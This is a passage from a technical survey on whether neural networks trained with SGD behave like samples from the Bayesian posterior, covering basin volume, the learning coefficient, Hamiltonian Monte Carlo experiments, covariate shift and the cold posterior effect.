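For a simple network on digits, α was about −0.18, so ten times as much data cut the distance by about a third. In a network with 100,000 weights, that would reduce the volume by more than 18,000 orders of magnitude.

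Poisoned data shrank basins more than the same amount of correct data did. Among networks trained on the same data with different batch sizes, those with larger basins tended to be more accurate. Basin volume can therefore be a useful guide to generalisation when comparing networks trained on the same data, but it can mislead when the training data differ.

The pattern failed on two tasks, modular arithmetic and classifying points on a spiral-shaped "swiss roll". On these tasks, networks trained on a large enough dataset sometimes had smaller basins than networks trained on even more data, though the differences were comparable to the variation between random seeds. Fan and colleagues point out that many small basins could together have more volume than a few large ones. That is possible, but nobody counted the basins, and this explanation would make the volume hypothesis compatible with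 either result.

### The learning coefficient

A different approach is to ask how fast the volume shrinks as the standard for a good fit gets stricter. Let V(e) be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most e. For small e,

V(e) ≈ c e^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the learning coefficient. (Some minima also have a factor that grows with the logarithm of 1/e.)

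With a single weight w and a loss of w², the excess loss is at most e when w lies between −√e and √e. The volume is the width of that interval, 2e^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the width is 2e^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Cutting e from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from about 0.63 to 0.2. The flatter minimum has the lower λ and keeps more of its volume as e shrinks.

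In an ordinary bowl with d weights, each weight contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ = d/2. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. For example, if the loss is w₁² and w₂ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the area where the loss is below e is 4√e, so λ is still 1/2. Neural networks have many such redundancies, so their coefficients are usually well below d/2.

The coefficient λ describes how fast the volume V(e) shrinks as e decreases, not how large the volume is. Losses of w² and 10,000w² both have λ = 1/2, but the interval of w with loss below e is a hundred times narrower for the second at every e. This is partly why Scherlis and Belrose measure V(e) itself.

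The coefficient matters for Bayesian inference because it determines how the posterior divides its probability as data accumulate. Take a region of weight space whose best mean loss is L, and suppose there are n training examples. The posterior penalises an excess loss of e by a factor of exp(−ne), so only weights with an excess of around 1/n or less count for much. Their volume is about c n^(−λ), which gives the whole region a posterior mass of roughly exp(−nL) c n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

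F ≈ nL + λ ln n + constant

Regions with lower free energy have more posterior probability. With few examples, a region with a low λ can have more probability than one with a lower loss. But n grows much faster than ln n, so the region with the lower loss eventually has more. The theory therefore predicts that the posterior jumps from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones as the dataset grows.

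### Pentagons and hexagons

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction on a network simple enough to analyse exactly. The network receives six numbers, only one of them nonzero, compresses them into two hidden values and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the two-dimensional hidden space, and in the important solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents only five of the inputs, while a hexagon represents all six.

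The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7. The hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. Their free energies are equal when

0.02055 n = 1.5 ln n + 2.75

The last term arises because the hexagon has larger weights, which the prior makes less likely. The solution is n ≈ 601, and the posterior samples did switch from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples. Without the prior term, the formula would predict a switch at about 445 examples, so its constants matter at this scale.

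Chen and colleagues then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. They started many runs near a square to make several stages easier to see. The loss stayed on one plateau, then dropped suddenly to another, and the plateaus matched the known polygons. The estimated learning coefficient rose at each drop. SGD thus moved from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss, the same order that the posterior follows as the amount of data grows.

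However, Chen and colleagues never saw SGD go from a pentagon to a hexagon. For the 1,000 examples SGD was trained on, the free energy formula gives the hexagon about 1,700 times as much posterior probability as the pentagon. They note that two regions can be far apart or have a high barrier between them, and that the move may be unlikely at any given step.

They therefore propose that every transition during SGD training has a counterpart in the posterior, but that a transition in the posterior need not have one in training. They call this the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis". Most of the observed transitions fit it. Two were inconclusive because their counterparts would occur at very small sample sizes, where the formula is unreliable.

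A shared order of stages is weak evidence that SGD samples from the posterior. The posterior moves through its stages as the amount of data grows, whereas SGD does so as it trains on a fixed dataset, and no theorem connects the two. A simple-to-complex order also has other explanations. In networks without nonlinear activations, for instance, theorists have derived it from gradient descent alone, which learns the strongest patterns first.

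### Later tests of the match

Larger networks show similar stages. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers trained to infer a linear rule from examples in the input. With a moderately diverse set of training tasks, the transformers first behaved like ridge regression, a general method that works for any such rule. Later they specialised in the rules they had been trained on. The paper explains this change by the trade-off between loss and complexity, and supports the explanation with estimates of the learning coefficient.

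Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to agents that learn from rewards, replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best possible average reward. Their agent moved around a grid to find a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the others. The agent first learned to move up and left at random, then to take a fixed route to the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Each time regret dropped sharply, the estimated coefficient jumped. The experiment tested the order of the stages but not how often training reaches each policy.

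Grokking allows a sharper test because the network already has almost no training loss when it starts to generalise. The formula then favours the region with the lower λ, so the coefficient should fall instead of rising. Cullen and colleagues found that, averaged over 100 runs, the estimated coefficient rose to a peak and then declined as test accuracy climbed. This supports the predicted direction but not the timing. The dataset was fixed, so the posterior did not change, and the long delay before generalisation must come from the dynamics of training.

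Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ, but the support for their account comes from the measured curve. The formulas do not establish that the generalising solution is simpler. For their main experiment, which used addition modulo 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the generalising formula gives 80,896 and the memorising one gives at most 27,136. These values are not comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer's weights as fixed. The generalising value would also be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer units.

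Fan and colleagues found what looks like the opposite when they trained a network on arithmetic modulo 97 for 5,000 passes instead of 500. Training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose sharply, but the volume of the basin shrank steadily. Both results can be right, because a basin can gain free directions, which lowers λ, while narrowing in the others. Cullen and colleagues saw signs of this late in training, when the average curvature rose while λ kept falling. But this doesn't explain the whole difference, because the volumes Fan and colleagues measured also shrank while the network was learning to generalise, and the curvature Cullen and colleagues measured was falling at that stage.

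Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, tried to account for regions that SGD cannot easily reach. In their theory, SGD's long-run distribution within a region is a tempered posterior, with a temperature that depends on how freely SGD can move there. They trained many small networks to separate two crescents of points and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD ended in one cluster more often than approximate posterior samples did. Correcting for accessibility made the two distributions nearly match. But Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose a length scale in the correction by checking which value made theory and experiment agree, so part of the match comes from that choice.

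Accessibility also limits the agreement between Adam and the posterior in the attention experiment described earlier. Lavie and colleagues filtered out training runs that got stuck at inferior minima, and they acknowledge that the agreement depends on this step, since posterior sampling at a positive temperature would eventually escape such minima.

### How reliable the samplers are

For most networks, nobody can calculate λ exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights near the trained solution w₀:

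λ̂ = (n/T) × (average loss of the samples − loss at w₀)

The samples come from a tempered posterior with T = ln n, with an added pull that keeps them near w₀. To see why this works, treat n times the excess loss as a particle's energy. At temperature T, the average energy is T/2 for a loss of w² and T/4 for a loss of w⁴, which is λT in both cases.

The samples usually come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradients from small batches. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested SGLD and four related samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. These networks multiply their input by a series of matrices. Their true λ is known from theory, so the error in each estimate can be measured.

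All five samplers could be accurate on average with the right step size. Plain SGLD was hard to tune because many of its runs diverged at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero. Two versions that adapt the step to each weight, based on RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked solutions correctly by λ. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version partly because it fails visibly when the step is too large. In a small language model, plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number without warning.

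Errors also depended on the kind of minimum. SGLD consistently underestimated λ at the flattest solutions but was accurate at more typical ones, where the two adaptive samplers overestimated it. This complicates any claim that λ rose or fell during training, because the bias may change as the network moves. In an earlier, extreme case, Chen and colleagues' sampler returned negative coefficients for some very flat squares, though they still considered the ranking reliable.

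No theorem guarantees that these samplers work for neural networks. The existing proofs roughly require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance from the origin. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when N is greater than 1. Good estimates on the benchmark are therefore an empirical finding, and networks with nonlinear activations may have kinds of flatness that the benchmark does not include.

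### Large regions that training might not reach

Even a perfect measurement of local volume would not determine how often SGD reaches a region. Scherlis and Belrose write the odds of ending in one region rather than another as the ratio of the regions' volumes multiplied by the ratio of how densely training fills them. The density ratio corresponds to the factor r in the argument about basins of attraction, and it cannot be inferred from local volume. They think it reasonable that the volume ratio usually matters more, but they did not measure the density ratio. They suggest that future work estimate the volume of a behaviour's basin of attraction, which is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces that behaviour.

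Total volume also depends on the number of regions. Pakman and colleagues distinguish the size of a single basin with low training loss from the total volume of weights that generalise well. Suppose that good networks form one region of volume 1,000, while bad ones form a million separate regions of volume 1. Measurements around individual networks would show the good region to be 1,000 times larger than each bad one, even though the bad regions would have 1,000 times as much volume in total. Local methods can't detect this because they start from networks that someone has already found.

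## Sampling the posterior of real networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves through weight space and, if it runs long enough, spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. It does not need to start from a trained network. Izmailov and colleagues ran it on image and text classifiers of practical size. Averages over their posterior samples beat SGD on ordinary test images but not on corrupted ones.

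### How HMC works

HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape. The height of the landscape, or potential energy, is the negative log posterior U(w). The particle also has a momentum m, with one number per weight, and a kinetic energy of ‖m‖²/2. Its total energy is

H(w, m) = U(w) + ‖m‖²/2

The function exp(−H) is the product of exp(−U(w)), which is proportional to the posterior, and a Gaussian for m. Drawing w and m together with probability proportional to exp(−H), then discarding m, would therefore give a sample of w from the posterior.

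The particle moves according to

dw = m dt, dm = −∇U(w) dt

As it rolls, it exchanges potential for kinetic energy and back, while H stays constant. It can therefore travel a long way without drifting into improbable territory. A computer has to approximate this motion with small steps, so each round of HMC goes as follows:

1. Draw a fresh momentum m from a standard Gaussian.
2. Take many "leapfrog" steps of size Δ. In each one, subtract (Δ/2)∇U(w) from m, add Δm to w, and subtract (Δ/2)∇U(w) from m again, using the gradient at the new position.
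3. Accept the final weights with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)). After a rejection, keep the old weights and count them once more as a sample.

The acceptance test corrects for the error introduced by finite steps. For example, a single weight with U = w²/2 that starts at w = 0 with momentum m = 1 has H = 0.5. A step of size 0.1 leads to w = 0.1 and m = 0.995, where H is 0.50001, and acceptance is almost certain. A step of size 1.5 leads to w = 1.5 and m = −0.125, where H is about 1.13, so the chance of acceptance is 53 per cent. In a real network the steps must be tiny. For Izmailov and colleagues' main image classifier, steps of 10⁻⁵ gave an average acceptance probability of 72 per cent, and steps of 10⁻⁴ gave 22 per cent.

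They let the particle roll for a time of πα/2 in each round, where α is the standard deviation of the prior. If the landscape came from the Gaussian prior alone, each weight would oscillate like a mass on a spring with a period of 2πα. After a quarter of a period, its position would depend only on the random starting momentum, so the new weights would be an independent draw. The data change the landscape, but the rule is still reasonable because the posterior was about as wide as the prior for most weights.

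The gradient and the acceptance test both use U, which is a sum over all training examples, so every leapfrog step needs a full pass through the training set. A gradient from a small batch would give the particle a slightly wrong push at each step, and H would no longer stay constant. Stochastic-gradient samplers use small batches despite this error. SGLD, described earlier, also skips the acceptance test. A version with momentum, SGHMC, adds friction to counteract the batch noise, as Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) describe in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*. These samplers need far less computation, but with a fixed step size SGLD settles on a distribution that differs from the posterior, as Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*.

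### Sixty million passes through the data

Izmailov and colleagues mainly used a 20-layer residual network, which they applied to CIFAR-10 and to CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For IMDB film reviews, they used a network that combines convolutional layers with an LSTM. To give the residual network a clean and smooth posterior, they replaced its ReLU units with a smooth alternative and also replaced batch normalisation, a standard component that makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch. None of the methods used data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of the images.

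The computation ran on 512 of Google's TPU chips, with the training data split equally among them. Each CIFAR-10 sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps and about an hour. The team ran three chains from different random starting weights, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, for a total of 720. Each leapfrog step requires a full pass through the training set, so the three chains took 3 × 290 × 70,248, or about 61 million, passes, compared with 500 for training one network with SGD. The team kept 120 samples for CIFAR-100 and 1,200 for the film reviews.

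To make a prediction, they averaged the class probabilities over all samples. On all three data sets, this average had higher accuracy and log-likelihood than both a single SGD network and a deep ensemble of 50 such networks. The log-likelihood is the average log probability that a method gives to the correct label, so confident mistakes lower it sharply. HMC also did well on five small regression tasks. On one of them, Boston house prices, two methods that need less compute had slightly smaller errors, but HMC had the better log-likelihood.

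The variance of the prior mattered little. Very small variances hurt performance somewhat, but the posterior average beat SGD at every variance the team tried. They conclude that the prior over functions depends more on the architecture than on the distribution of the weights. This may not hold for every architecture, since the spread of the weights made a large difference in the deep tanh networks described earlier.

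### How close the predictions are

Izmailov and colleagues used two measures of how closely other methods match HMC's predictions. "Agreement" is the share of test inputs for which two methods give the highest probability to the same class. The total variation distance compares all the probabilities:

TV = (1/n) Σᵢ ½ Σⱼ |p̂(j|xᵢ) − p(j|xᵢ)|

Here p̂ and p are the two methods' probabilities for class j on test input xᵢ. If HMC gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an ensemble gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the distance for that input is 0.2, although both methods predict the same class.

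The table shows results for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same test images with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. The first row compares one HMC chain with the average of the other two, and so indicates how close a match one could expect.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | TV | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | TV, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
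| HMC, one chain | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Ensemble of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| SGHMC, cyclical step size | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% | 0.194 |

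On clean images, the ensemble of trained networks was about as close to HMC as SGLD was, even though only SGLD is designed to sample from the posterior. The ensemble was closer than mean-field variational inference, which fits a simple Gaussian to the posterior and reached an agreement of 88.8 per cent. So on these images, SGD with different random starts approximates the posterior's predictions fairly well. On corrupted images, every method was much further from HMC than the HMC chains were from each other.

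### One sample and one trained network

The row for a single SGD network compares one network with an average over hundreds, and a single posterior sample would differ from that average too. The ensemble of 50 is a fairer comparison for predictions, because it would resemble an average over 50 posterior samples if SGD sampled from the posterior. Its agreement on clean images is 2.5 points lower than the agreement between chains, though part of that gap may come from its smaller number of networks.

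Even if the averages matched perfectly, the individual networks could still differ. If the average probability for "cat" is 0.6, every network might give 0.6, or six in ten might be certain of "cat" and the rest certain of something else. Izmailov and colleagues saw the second pattern on some images, where a chain's probability for the correct class swung between near one and near zero. The average was well calibrated even though many of the individual networks were overconfident.

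They also found that posterior samples are individually worse than SGD networks and have a higher training loss. The theory of the learning coefficient would predict this, because at T = 1 posterior samples have an average loss roughly λ/n above that of the best weights nearby. With 40,960 training images and an invented λ of 4,000, the excess is about 0.1, enough to lower a typical probability for the correct label from nearly 100 to about 90 per cent. Far more weights have a loss at that level than at the minimum. SGD keeps reducing the loss, so it ends at weights that posterior sampling would rarely produce.

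Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, compared single networks with averages on six small regression tasks. Their networks had two hidden layers of 16 tanh units. They sampled with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a form of HMC that sets its own step size and path length, and discarded any chain that predicted worse than a straight-line fit. The table gives the typical size of the test errors (root mean squared error), so lower is better.

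| Data | One trained network | One posterior sample | Ensemble of 12 | Posterior average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.252 | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.182 |
| Bike sharing | 0.374 | 0.362 | 0.365 | 0.253 |
| Concrete | 0.317 | 0.554 | 0.282 | 0.258 |
| Energy | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| Protein | 0.804 | 1.077 | 0.803 | 0.716 |
| Yacht | 0.108 | 0.032 | 0.103 | 0.022 |

The posterior average performed best on all six tasks, but single posterior samples were clearly worse than single trained networks on three of them. Averaging helped the posterior samples much more than the trained networks. On the protein data, it removed about 56 per cent of the posterior samples' squared error but less than 1 per cent of the trained networks' squared error. Averaging cancels only errors that differ between networks, so the trained networks must have made nearly the same errors, while the posterior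 samples varied widely. In the theory of infinitely wide networks, by contrast, trained networks vary at least as much as posterior samples. These results are strong evidence that training small networks can produce a narrower range of functions than the posterior contains.

### Corrupted images

On clean CIFAR-10 images, HMC was about six percentage points more accurate than a single SGD network. On corrupted images, the two were equally accurate on average, but HMC was less accurate when the corruption was severe. With the strongest pixelation, HMC's accuracy was 44 per cent and SGD's was 69 per cent, though a person could still recognise the images. Ensembles and SGLD were consistently more robust than HMC. Among the stochastic-gradient samplers in the table, the one that matched HMC best was also the least robust, so the methods that need less compute seem to have been more robust because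 they approximated the posterior poorly.

Single samples did even worse. Izmailov and colleagues trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and added heavy noise to the test images. An SGD network still classified almost 60 per cent of them correctly, while a single HMC sample classified only around 20 per cent correctly.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) followed this up in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. "Covariate shift" means that the inputs change between training and use while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. For one convolutional network and one choice of prior, the posterior average did no better than guessing on digits with added fog or brightness, whereas an ensemble stayed above 90 per cent accuracy. When the same kind of network was trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, the posterior average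 was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than a single trained network.

The posterior average was competitive under some kinds of shift, such as when digits had been rotated, sheared or moved. In another experiment, ten pixels revealed the correct label during training but not at test time. The convolutional network's posterior average scored 64.3 per cent, against 48.6 per cent for a single trained network and 73.0 per cent for an ensemble. In the earlier study, HMC was also slightly better than an ensemble at detecting images from a different dataset. Given one CIFAR-10 image and one house number, it was less confident about the house number 88 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the ensemble.

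### A pixel that is always black

The explanation for the failures starts with pixels near the edge of handwritten digits, which are black in every training image. Write xₖ for the value of such a pixel and wₖ for a weight that connects it to a unit in the first layer. The unit receives the sum of all its pixels times their weights, and the term wₖxₖ is always zero. The likelihood therefore does not depend on wₖ. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior splits into two factors:

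p(w|S) = p(all other weights|S) × p(wₖ)

The training data have no effect on wₖ, which keeps its full prior spread. Every posterior sample contains a fresh random value for it.

Training with weight decay instead shrinks wₖ to near zero, which is also its most probable value under a Gaussian prior. The loss has no gradient with respect to wₖ, so each step only multiplies the weight by a number slightly below one. With a factor of 0.999, less than 1 per cent of its starting value remains after 5,000 steps.

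This matters only when the image is corrupted. Suppose 100 edge pixels change from 0 to 1. The extra input to each unit is then a sum of 100 random weights. With the prior standard deviation of 0.1 that Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues used for digits, that sum has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 = 1, which can easily overwhelm the real signal. In the network trained with weight decay, the extra input is close to zero.

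Averaging over many posterior samples cancels the random contributions in a linear model, where their mean is zero, but not in a network with ReLU units, which cut off negative values. If a unit's usual input is 0 and the corruption adds standard Gaussian noise, its average output rises from 0 to about 0.4, and the next layer receives a systematic error.

Pixels that are always black are a special case. If two neighbouring pixels have equal values in every training image, only the sum of their weights affects the training outputs, and their difference keeps its prior spread. Noise that makes the pixels unequal makes the outputs depend on that difference. The same holds for any linear relation that all training inputs satisfy. In convolutional layers, only relations within the small patches that each filter covers matter. Rotating or shifting a digit mostly preserves these relations, while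 adding noise breaks them, which fits the pattern of successes and failures.

To test this account, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues measured the first layer's weights along directions in which the training images hardly vary. In HMC samples, these weights had almost exactly the spread of the prior, while in trained networks they were close to zero. Noise along such directions hurt the posterior average much more than it hurt a trained network, but the two were about equally robust to noise along the directions of greatest variation.

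They also changed the prior to allow little spread in directions where the data do not vary. For a convolutional network on noisy digits, this raised the posterior average's accuracy from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent. It did not help with fog and brightness corruptions, which raise the average pixel value and so shift a filter's output by that rise times the sum of the filter's weights. A prior that kept this sum small helped a great deal. These improvements support the mechanism well, but neither prior removed the whole gap, so it may not be the only one.

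An appendix reports that networks trained without weight decay or any other regularisation were still fairly robust, because their starting weights were small and the weights on black pixels kept their starting values. Larger starting weights made SGD less robust to most corruptions. So part of the gap between SGD and the posterior comes from drawing the starting weights from a narrower distribution than the prior. If the two distributions were the same and plain SGD ran without weight decay, the weights on black pixels would have the same spread under SGD as under the posterior, like the unconstrained weight in the linear regression example.

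Small training sets cause a similar problem without any corruption, because many patterns that hold across 50 images fail on the next thousand. With 50 digits, a trained network scored 66.4 per cent and the HMC average scored 53.4 per cent. With 100 digits the scores were 74.3 and 65.4 per cent, and with 1,000 they were 90.2 and 90.3 per cent. Trained networks also tended to lead by the most with few images in the guess-and-check and Wang–Landau experiments, and the HMC results show that this also happens under the softmax posterior.

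### Did the chains reach the posterior?

HMC is only guaranteed to sample from the posterior as the number of steps goes to infinity, and nobody can prove that a given run was long enough. The usual check compares several chains started from different points, using a statistic called R̂. This is roughly the variance of a quantity across all chains combined, divided by its average variance within each chain. It is close to 1 if every chain has covered the same range. If a weight stays near 1 in one chain and near −1 in another, with a variance of 0.01 in each, R̂ is about 300.

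In prediction space, Izmailov and colleagues' chains appeared to mix well, with R̂ below 1.1 for about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on the film reviews. In weight space, R̂ was also small for most weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling from different regions. This may be harmless, because swapping a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its predictions, and a chain can miss those swapped copies without affecting the predictions.

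More seriously, all the chains might miss the same region. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that undiscovered regions could contain most of the posterior probability. R̂ cannot detect this, since it only compares regions the chains have visited. Much like SGD, HMC starts at random weights and follows gradients downhill before it settles, so both may end up in regions that are easy to reach. If so, the match between HMC and ensembles would overstate how close SGD is to the true posterior.

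There is some evidence that the chains were not badly trapped. For the same total computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one long chain, and a single chain produced quite varied predictions. Izmailov and colleagues infer that the posterior contains large connected regions with many different functions, and that HMC can explore these regions without jumping between isolated peaks.

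Their success also depended on careful tuning. Sommer and colleagues found that HMC with fixed settings beat a straight-line fit in only 1 per cent of their experiments. NUTS did much better, but with ReLU units its chains often got stuck almost immediately. Even with tanh units, it became less reliable in more complex networks.

Mohan and Scaife (2024) ran an independent test in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification*. They sorted galaxies into two types from radio telescope images, using 584 training images and a convolutional network with 232,444 weights. Two chains of 200,000 steps took 170 hours on two Nvidia A100 chips. Each trajectory was about one-thirtieth as long as Izmailov and colleagues' rule suggests, so successive samples were very similar, and the final analysis used only one in a thousand. The convergence checks were weaker than the earlier study's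 because they covered only the last layer's weights, the loss and the accuracy.

HMC misclassified 6.2 per cent of the test galaxies, or 4.2 per cent when training included randomly rotated images. An ensemble of ten networks misclassified 7.7 per cent. These differences are small, since each of the 104 test galaxies accounts for almost one percentage point. The methods differed more in calibration. HMC's predicted uncertainty matched its actual errors much better than the ensemble's did, with a calibration error of 12.7 against 24.4. HMC was also the only method that clearly separated familiar galaxies from those observed with a different telescope. This is consistent with the results on corrupted images, because a method can distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones and still classify them badly.

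### Samplers that start from trained networks

More recent work avoids most of HMC's computation by training several networks in the usual way and then starting a sampler from each one. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) explains that trained networks already lie in regions of high probability, and that using several of them covers several of the posterior's separate peaks. The resulting collections of samples are called "Bayesian deep ensembles".

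Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that this has made sampling practical. They say that once a chain has a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as training did. The largest success they list sampled 218 million weights in a language model with eight billion. They also recommend dropping the acceptance test because it rejects most proposals in high dimensions. They argue that a poor starting point or too few samples usually causes a larger error than finite steps do.

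In *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry*, Schlager, Sommer and colleagues (2026) reused information from the optimiser to adjust the sampler's steps for each layer. Sampling raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 modestly, from 90.2 per cent for the plain ensemble to about 91.5 per cent, and improved the log-likelihood more noticeably. Their theoretical argument assumes that the landscape around each trained network is a quadratic bowl.

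*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) reports results for two such samplers on 30 tabular data sets. One improved the log-likelihood by less than half a per cent on average. For the other, an extensive search found no settings that let it move without predicting worse than the ensemble. This is a problem for sampling from the posterior, because a sampler that barely moves returns little more than the networks it started from.

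Some of these methods are designed to sample from a distribution other than the ordinary posterior. In *Humble your Overconfident Networks*, Millard, Zhao and colleagues (2025) divide the log-likelihood by the number of training examples, so that the whole training set counts as much as one example normally would. They acknowledge that this changes the target distribution and justify the change by the good predictions it produces.

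Starting from trained networks is reasonable for improving predictions, but it makes these samplers a poor test of whether SGD samples from the posterior. Sommer and Rügamer write that in such high dimensions a sampler's path stays local. The number of chains in each region then depends on how often training reached that region. In the earlier example of two valleys, the wide one held 90 per cent of the probability, but runs without noise split evenly between them. Chains that start from those runs and never leave their valleys will give the two equal weight, however well each chain samples its surroundings. The result is correct only if training already finds regions in proportion to their posterior probability, which is the hypothesis being tested.

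## Why colder posteriors often predict better

On clean images, averages over HMC samples at T = 1 predicted better than SGD. A year earlier, Wenzel and colleagues had reported the opposite for a similar network, using a sampler that needed less computation. At T = 1 their posterior average did worse than a single trained network, and cooling the posterior removed the deficit. Whether this cold posterior effect is a reason to say that SGD samples from a cold posterior instead of the ordinary one depends on what causes it. Researchers have proposed about half a dozen causes.

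### Cooling an image classifier

Wenzel and colleagues' main experiment used ResNet-20, a residual network with 20 layers, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Every weight had a standard Gaussian prior. Their sampler is a version of Langevin dynamics with momentum. With step size h and friction γ, each step is

m ← (1 − hγ) m − h ∇Û(w) + √(2γhT) ξ

w ← w + h m

where Û is an estimate of U from a small batch and ξ is standard Gaussian noise. At T = 0 the noise term vanishes, and what remains is exactly SGD with momentum. The sampler ran for 1,500 passes through the data. Its step size shrank to zero over each cycle of 50 passes, and the team kept the network at the end of each cycle, 27 in all.

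At T = 1 the averaged predictions of these networks were 88.2 per cent accurate, while a single network trained with SGD reached 92.2 per cent. Temperatures below 1/10 clearly improved both accuracy and cross-entropy. Even at T = 10⁻⁴, the average beat both the T = 1 average and the single SGD network. Izmailov and colleagues later reran the code and got 87.5 per cent accuracy at T = 1 and 91.1 per cent at T = 0.1. On film reviews, Wenzel and colleagues got the best results at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

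A bad sampler could produce the same pattern, so they checked theirs in several ways. If the sampler is accurate, the average of w·∇U(w), divided by the number of weights, should equal T. For a single weight with U = w²/2, the tempered posterior has variance T, and w·∇U is w², which averages T. For the image classifier at T = 1, the result was 0.94, compared with 1.7 for a cruder version of the sampler with a constant step size and no adjustment for differences between layers. A similar check on the momentum also gave a value close to the ideal.

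These checks are local, though, so a sampler that explored one valley correctly but never found the others could pass both. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) used the same sampler and checks in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, and they concede that the sampler may be inaccurate even when it passes.

Wenzel and colleagues also compared the sampler with HMC on tiny networks, using 100 training points whose labels came from a random network drawn from the prior. T = 1 must be best on average in this setup, because the prior and the likelihood are both correct, and both samplers did best there. This comparison used full batches, so it could not reveal errors due to batch noise. A separate experiment varied the batch size from 32 to 256, and temperatures below 1 beat T = 1 at every size. Averaging more than 27 networks would have helped little at T = 1, since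 extrapolating to infinitely many samples lowered the cross-entropy only from about 0.36 to 0.34, still well above the 0.28 that Izmailov and colleagues measured at T = 0.1.

### Tempering the posterior or only the likelihood

"Cooling" can refer to two operations. Wenzel and colleagues raise the whole posterior to the power 1/T, which gives p(S|w)^(1/T) p(w)^(1/T). Other researchers temper only the likelihood, which gives p(S|w)^(1/T) p(w).

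Cooling the whole posterior and cooling only the likelihood are closely related when the prior is Gaussian, because raising a Gaussian to the power 1/T gives another Gaussian with T times the variance. Cooling the whole posterior to T = 0.01 with a prior standard deviation of 1 is therefore the same as cooling only the likelihood to T = 0.01 with a prior standard deviation of 0.1. Noci and colleagues point out that the distinction hardly matters in practice if one also searches over prior variances. It does matter if the prior is fixed, because cooling the whole posterior then narrows the prior as well as counting the data more than once. It also matters for heavy-tailed priors. The density of a Cauchy prior falls off as w⁻² for large weights, but its tenth power falls off as w⁻²⁰, and changing the width of a Cauchy prior can't reproduce that faster decay.

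Cooling was common before anyone studied it. Variational methods, which fit a simple distribution to the posterior, often shrink the term that keeps the fit close to the prior. Published work had multiplied this term by factors from 1/2 down to 10⁻⁵, and Wenzel and colleagues show that shrinking it amounts to tempering the likelihood. One team had cooled its sampler through an implementation mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

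### Data augmentation

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the training procedure randomly flipped each image and shifted it by up to four pixels. Izmailov and colleagues reran the code with and without this augmentation. They also tried two kinds of normalisation, because batch normalisation complicates the likelihood. Lower cross-entropy means better predictions.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Cross-entropy, T = 1 | Cross-entropy, T = 0.1 |
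|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
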